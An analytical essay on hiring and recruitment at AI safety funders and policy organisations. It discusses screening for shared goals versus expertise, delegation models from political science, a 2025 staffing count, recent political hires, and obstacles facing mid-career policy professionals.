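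Samin may well be right about many of the fellows, but that would not mean Horizon's selection had failed, because Horizon says publicly that it does not screen for belief in long-term AI risks. One commenter thought donors should instead ask how far expertise in technology policy leads to the outcomes they want. The commenter accepted that the correlation might be low or even negative, but doubted that a rival programme limited to people worried about existential risk could place fellows as successfully.

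Another commenter in the thread proposed better ways to judge a candidate than asking whether she is "an x-risk person". If a senator asked her what he needed to know about AI, how would she answer? Could she have a substantive fifteen-minute discussion with a staffer about a well-known piece of writing on AI risk? If the senator let her work on anything in his technology portfolio, what would she choose? The commenter also thought that asking for her biggest priorities in AI policy was much more useful than asking whether existential risk is important, because it is so easy to say yes.

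Someone objected that the field had been "burnt many times" by giving money to people who said they cared about safety, without checking whether they thought AI might kill everyone and treated that as a top priority. This is a serious worry, but it supports the commenter's questions better than a test of membership, because people who merely profess concern can pass a membership test, while someone given a free choice of work has to reveal what she would do. Dickens wrote that even sincere concern is not enough, because people who worried about existential risk had founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and he thought all three had increased it.

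Asking candidates what they would work on if they could choose freely mainly tests their goals, while asking them to discuss a well-known text tests how much context they have. The nuclear lawyer might answer the first question well and fail the second, in which case an employer could reasonably give her a reading list and ask her again a month later.

### How much disagreement is expertise worth?

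Political scientists have long studied a similar choice, in which a legislature (the *principal*) picks an agency or official (the *agent*) to make a decision for it. According to the *ally principle*, it should choose the agent whose aims are closest to its own. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) examines which assumptions such results depend on. According to the summary of that work in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010), the principle holds when agents are fully informed and differ only in their aims. It can fail when they also differ in ability, as an inexperienced insider and an expert outsider do.

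A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose possible decisions lie along a line, with the employer's preferred decision at zero. An employee aims for a point *b*, her bias, and misses it by a random error *e* that averages zero and has variance *v*. If the employer's loss is the square of the decision's distance from zero, the expected loss is the average of (*b* + *e*)², which equals *b*² + *v*.

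If an insider has no bias and an error variance of 9, and an outsider has a bias of *b* and an error variance of 1, the insider's expected loss is 9 and the outsider's is *b*² + 1. The outsider is the better choice when *b*² is less than 8, the difference between the two variances, or when her bias is below about 2.8. The insider's typical error is 3, so the outsider can disagree with her employer by almost as much as the insider typically gets things wrong and still be the better choice. These numbers, like all those that follow, are only illustrative, and nobody has measured either bias or error variance for real candidates.

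The result depends on how much discretion the job carries. If the employer sets the goals and the outsider decides only how to pursue them, perhaps half her bias will reach the final decision. She is then the better choice up to a bias of about 5.7, provided that supervision doesn't also waste her expertise. Short contracts are one way to limit discretion. Someone who introduces lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations in the field recommended hiring them for particular projects first.

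Deciding which laws to pursue is different, because years in Congress may add little to a person's judgement of whether a law would reduce existential risk. If the outsider's error variance is 7 instead of 1, she is the better choice only if her bias is below about 1.4.

Bias also matters more over many decisions, because independent errors tend to cancel out and bias does not. Suppose each candidate would make nine decisions and the employer cares about their average. The variance of the insider's average error falls from 9 to 1, and the outsider's from 1 to one-ninth, but the outsider's bias stays the same, so she is now the better hire only if it is below about 0.9. This is the best argument for strict screening of directors and senior grantmakers, who set an organisation's direction for years.

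However, errors cancel out only if they are independent, and colleagues who have read the same books and talk mostly to one another tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose four unbiased insiders average their judgements, each with an error variance of 9 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two people's errors. Adding a fifth such insider brings the group's expected loss to 5.4. Adding an outsider with bias *b*, whose errors have the same variance but are uncorrelated with theirs, brings it to 3.96 plus *b*²/25, because her bias makes up only a fifth of the average. She is the better choice up to a bias of 6, even without extra expertise. If the insiders' errors were also uncorrelated with one another, she would never be better than another insider.

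People can also share a goal and disagree about the facts. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) models an agent who must spend effort gathering information before choosing between options on a principal's behalf. The principal can do better with an agent whose initial beliefs differ from her own. In this model, a principal who is 90% confident that one of two options is right should choose an agent who is only 75% confident, because the less certain agent will investigate more. But an agent whose beliefs are too far from hers is no help, because his initial leaning will distort his decision. By this reasoning, an employer who is nearly sure about short timelines might benefit from a policy director who is less sure.

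Jo adds the complication that managers are reluctant to overrule their staff. Suppose a funder wants an outcome at 0, a think tank's staff want 3, and the director will overrule them only if their choice is more than 1 away from what he wants. If the director also wants 0, the staff can choose 1 without being overruled. If he wants −1, they can go no higher than 0, which is what the funder wanted. So a funder whose think tank leans too far towards research might do best with a director from political campaigns who cares more about advocacy than the funder does.

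## How hiring and recruitment have changed

In 2025, AI safety funders had hardly any grantmakers with a background in political campaigns, according to a count by an advocacy director who urged five of the funders to hire political experts. Nobody appears to have published another count, so his is the baseline for judging what has changed since.

### The 2025 staffing count

Complaints about the funders' lack of policy experience go back further. In an earlier EA Forum exchange, a commenter noted that all four managers listed by the Long-Term Future Fund had computer science degrees and none had worked in policy, and that neither of Open Philanthropy's two AI governance staff had worked in government or at a policy organisation. But the fund's webpage was out of date and omitted a manager who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns. Another manager doubted that people with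 policy backgrounds would be keener on policy grants. This manager had a background in forecasting and was no more optimistic about forecasting grants than colleagues were.

The advocacy director also relied on public profiles, so he could have made the same kind of mistake. He reduced the risk by sending a draft to all five funders a week before publication, and several pointed out errors.

He covered Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Where he could, he looked only at staff who worked on AI governance. One person clearly passed his test for expertise in political advocacy. Five were "close calls", with two to four years of advocacy or an unclear record, and ten had roughly a year's worth of internships or side projects. He counted each close call as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one:

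1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

He also found 15 people with mainly research backgrounds. To these he added the other half of each close call, and half of each of three people among the ten who had done substantial research:

15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

The ratio of researchers to advocacy experts was 19 to 5, or 3.8 to 1. This ratio depends heavily on how borderline cases were counted, including vacancies that Longview had not yet filled.

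| How to count | Advocates | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director's method | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| All close calls as advocates | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| All close calls as researchers | 2.5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| The director's method, without the ten people with minor experience | 3.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |

Researchers outnumber advocates by more than two to one in every row, so there was an imbalance by his definitions, but its size is much less certain. He also counted a few recent graduates as researchers because most of their experience had been academic, so part of the gap may be between young and experienced staff.

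He wanted the funders to give political experts the same standing as their other staff, so that their advice would carry more weight. He wanted Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic to create new posts, the Survival and Flourishing Fund to find a grant recommender who knew Washington politics well, and Longview to fill its openings with advocates instead of governance researchers.

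He suggested job boards including Daybook, Roll Call Jobs and Tom Manatos Jobs. He also thought job descriptions should make clear that political people were welcome, because EA's reputation for political naivety put them off. One grant manager who read the draft replied that public complaints like his could also make political people harder to recruit.

### Political hires at the largest funder

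Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had already started hiring political staff when the count came out. Michael Brownlie joined in March 2025 to lead government relations after two decades in Congress, most recently as chief of staff to Senator Kyrsten Sinema, according to Coefficient Giving's *Michael Brownlie*. Melanie Harris, a former White House budget and House committee official, joined in April. The director counted one expert hired by the funder that April, presumably Harris, and seems to have left out Brownlie because the count covered people who evaluate grants. Including Brownlie would lower the ratio from 3.8 to 3.2.

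In October 2025, the funder Coefficient Giving advertised for one or two more policy advisers in *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*. It wanted candidates with a strong record of changing federal policy while working in the executive branch, in Congress, or at a think tank or advocacy group in close contact with officials. It expected advisers to have five to ten or more years' experience and senior advisers to have at least ten. Basic familiarity with AI policy was "preferred but not required", and candidates could instead show a record of learning new policy subjects quickly.

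The desirable traits still included alignment with the funder's mission of helping others as much as it can with its resources. That mission is broader than preventing an AI catastrophe and very close to the idea behind EA. The funder had therefore relaxed its demand for context but still wanted candidates to share its goals.

The same job appeared on Daybook as Open Philanthropy's *(Senior) Policy Advisor*. The director had recommended Daybook a few months earlier and may have influenced the decision to list the job there. But he cannot have prompted the broader search for political staff, because Open Philanthropy was already advertising for a policy adviser with federal experience by January 2025.

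Two senior policy advisers started the following spring. Zachary Atran, the former aide to Congressman Ted Lieu, had worked on the House's bipartisan AI task force and, before that, for the technology trade group TechNet, according to Coefficient Giving. Pavan Chima had been a British diplomat for over a decade, last serving as deputy ambassador to Libya, and had then worked on AI policy at Amazon, according to Coefficient Giving's *Pavan Chima*. They probably filled the posts advertised in October, since the funder planned to make offers by early January, but their biographies do not cover how they were recruited.

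Harris had also worked in Amazon's cloud computing business, according to Coefficient Giving. All three advisers therefore had experience in both the technology industry and government. This may help them understand the companies they want to regulate, but it would not reassure critics who worry about those companies' influence.

A bigger change came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving appointed Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy. Watney had spent his career in Washington think tanks, co-founding the Institute for Progress after working at the Progressive Policy Institute, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center. He took charge of US AI policy, which had belonged to Muehlhauser's team, as well as government relations and a fund for economic growth. Muehlhauser helped recruit him, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of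 Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney then began hiring a team, including grantmakers who would each allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes much more, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*.

Watney is only partly an outsider, however. He is a mainstream policy professional who had worked at established think tanks, but Open Philanthropy already knew him well. It had long admired his work and was an early funder of the Institute for Progress. He might not count as an expert by the advocacy director's test, which excludes research at think tanks, unless he had also spent enough time persuading officials.

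Much less is known about the other four funders. Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June 2025, and its grantmaking staff grew from four to ten within a year, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. It is unclear where the new staff worked before, which matters for any update of the count. Adding Atran and Chima to the director's original figures lowers the ratio to 2.7. If Longview's six additional grantmakers all had research backgrounds and joined after the count, the ratio would rise back to about 3.6.

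### What think tanks ask for

IAPS and GovAI have also advertised senior jobs that someone from Congress or an agency could reasonably apply for. Early in 2026, IAPS, a think tank, sought a *Policy Director* to set its policy priorities, build relationships with Congress and federal agencies, and manage at least two people. That summer, GovAI sought a *Head of US Policy* to direct its federal policy research and lead its expansion in Washington.

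| Post | Policy experience | Knowledge of AI | Shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy adviser, Coefficient Giving | Record of changing federal policy; usually 5–10 or more years | Basic familiarity preferred | Alignment with the funder's mission |
| Policy director, IAPS | Experience engaging policymakers; government service preferred | Experience in frontier AI policy strongly preferred | Not listed |
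| Head of US policy, GovAI | Record of working effectively in Washington; no minimum number of years | High degree of understanding of AI policy | Excitement about GovAI's mission, listed first |

The nuclear regulator's lawyer from the earlier example would have the best chance at Coefficient Giving, provided she had helped change federal policy. At GovAI, she would first have to learn a lot about AI policy. IAPS would let her apply without AI policy experience but might well prefer someone who had it. IAPS may also ask about goals in interviews, even though its advertisement did not list them.

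GovAI also wanted someone committed to balanced analysis who would not argue for predetermined conclusions. This would suit a congressional committee's analyst better than a campaigner. *DC Chief of Staff*, another GovAI advertisement that summer, still described the head of US policy as a role to be filled. By November, GovAI hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens over the coming years (GovAI, 2026). If it does, it will have to decide many times whether to hire from government or from its own fellowships.

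### Programmes for experienced people

Government staff can now learn about AI before applying for jobs in the field, without leaving their current ones. GovAI says its US AI Policy Program takes staff from Congress and the executive branch, as well as think tank researchers, whether or not they already work on AI. The programme is free and lasts 12 weeks, with evening sessions and a time commitment of about five hours a week. To list it on their résumés, participants must attend at least nine sessions, write a policy memo or op-ed, and pass an interview-based exam. GovAI plans to limit the free dinner to $20 per person and tells participants to check with their ethics offices before accepting it.

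Three groups had finished the programme by November 2026, and a fourth was due to finish in December. The programme gives policy professionals the context that employers often find they lack, and they risk very little by trying it. But many may stay in government, which would help officials understand AI without adding staff to AI governance groups. GovAI has not said how many participants have changed jobs.

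Horizon's main fellowship also accepts senior people, but it does not require policy experience. For placements beginning in 2027, Horizon offered salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience. It also runs the Career Accelerator, a nine-month online programme for people who want to move into policy. The programme matches them with mentors who are experienced policy practitioners (Horizon, 2026), so the mainstream professionals take part as teachers. In July 2026, according to Opportunity Desk, Horizon sought both policy and technical talent for a fellowship that places people in executive branch offices to work on AI security. That fellowship also supplies staff to the government, not to AI governance groups.

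IAPS has been planning activities for senior policy professionals since at least 2025. That year, in *(Senior) Programs Associate*, it sought someone to help create them and suggested non-residential fellowships and secondments. More than a year later, *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* still listed a network of non-residential fellows among the ideas that a new employee might develop. Other ideas included a year-long residency for people with a proven record and a project of their own, an affiliation of 6 to 12 months for senior people in government or industry, and an advisory council whose members would have influence in Washington.

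These arrangements would let IAPS use senior people's knowledge and contacts without giving them permanent jobs. A former official could also find out whether she liked the work before committing to it. But IAPS had only four people on its programmes team and admitted that it had more good ideas than it could carry out.

### Why experienced outsiders still struggle to get in

Many employers in AI safety still rely on recommendations from people they know. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Having worked directly with the employer, or with someone the employer trusted, helped a candidate most. Employers gave a lot of weight to assessments from known AI safety researchers and little to ordinary academic references. MATS thought this was because employers had too few senior staff to supervise new people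 and so could not risk a bad hire.

Most of these interviews concerned technical research. In the few about governance, interviewees identified the main gap as policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Outsiders who could fill that gap tend to have references from people governance employers do not know. MATS suggested placing its trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. That would give insiders some government experience, but they would need many years to match Brownlie's.

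Payments for referrals may add to the problem. When Coefficient Giving advertised jobs on Watney's team on the EA Forum in July 2026, it offered $5,000 for a referral that led to a hire. IAPS offered a $500 referral payment for one of its jobs in 2025. Such payments will mostly bring in friends of people already in the field, though an employer with several former congressional aides on staff could use them to find more former aides. IAPS now refuses applicants' requests to meet staff involved in hiring, which limits one advantage of having connections.

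The two job-seekers who had interviewed employers about alignment and competence conducted 25 more interviews in 2026. Eighteen were with professionals trying to enter AI safety after an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law, government and policy. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had ever made. One went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. Seven reached a point where they felt unable to keep trying.

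In interviews, five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to assess values but really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. These accounts support the worry that employers mistake unfamiliarity with the community for a lack of commitment.

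They do not show how common the mistake is. Most of the career changers had come forward because of the pair's first article, so frustrated people may be overrepresented in the sample. The pair did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking, or policy professionals from the rest. But two interviewees with more than 25 years' experience each, one in international policy and one in government, knew groups of colleagues who were considering the same move. If they are right, employers who say they cannot find experienced people who share their goals may not have searched widely.

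Employers could also approach people directly. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends headhunting mid-career people instead of waiting for them to apply. The closest thing it identifies to an existing entry route designed for them is a workshop that may never run again. The proposal is modelled on an invitation-only event that introduced champion debaters to AI safety. It is meant to find founders, but a think tank could use the same approach to recruit Senate committee staff.

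Surveys find that senior people are the hardest to recruit, though mostly for work other than policy. MATS found a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others, and Zurek thought heads of operations and chiefs of staff were particularly scarce. But there are plenty of junior applicants. IAPS had nearly 6,000 applicants for 30 fellowship places in 2025, and GovAI's full-time fellowship attracts nearly 20,000 applications a year for just over 100 places, so each accepts about one in 200.

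The most direct evidence on senior policy hiring comes from GovAI, which called the lack of a dedicated leader the largest constraint on its plans for Washington. Zurek found "close to zero" public information about what governance organisations need when they hire. Employers do not seem to publish how many former officials apply or how far they get, so outsiders can identify only those who were hired, and only when a staff biography mentions their previous jobs.
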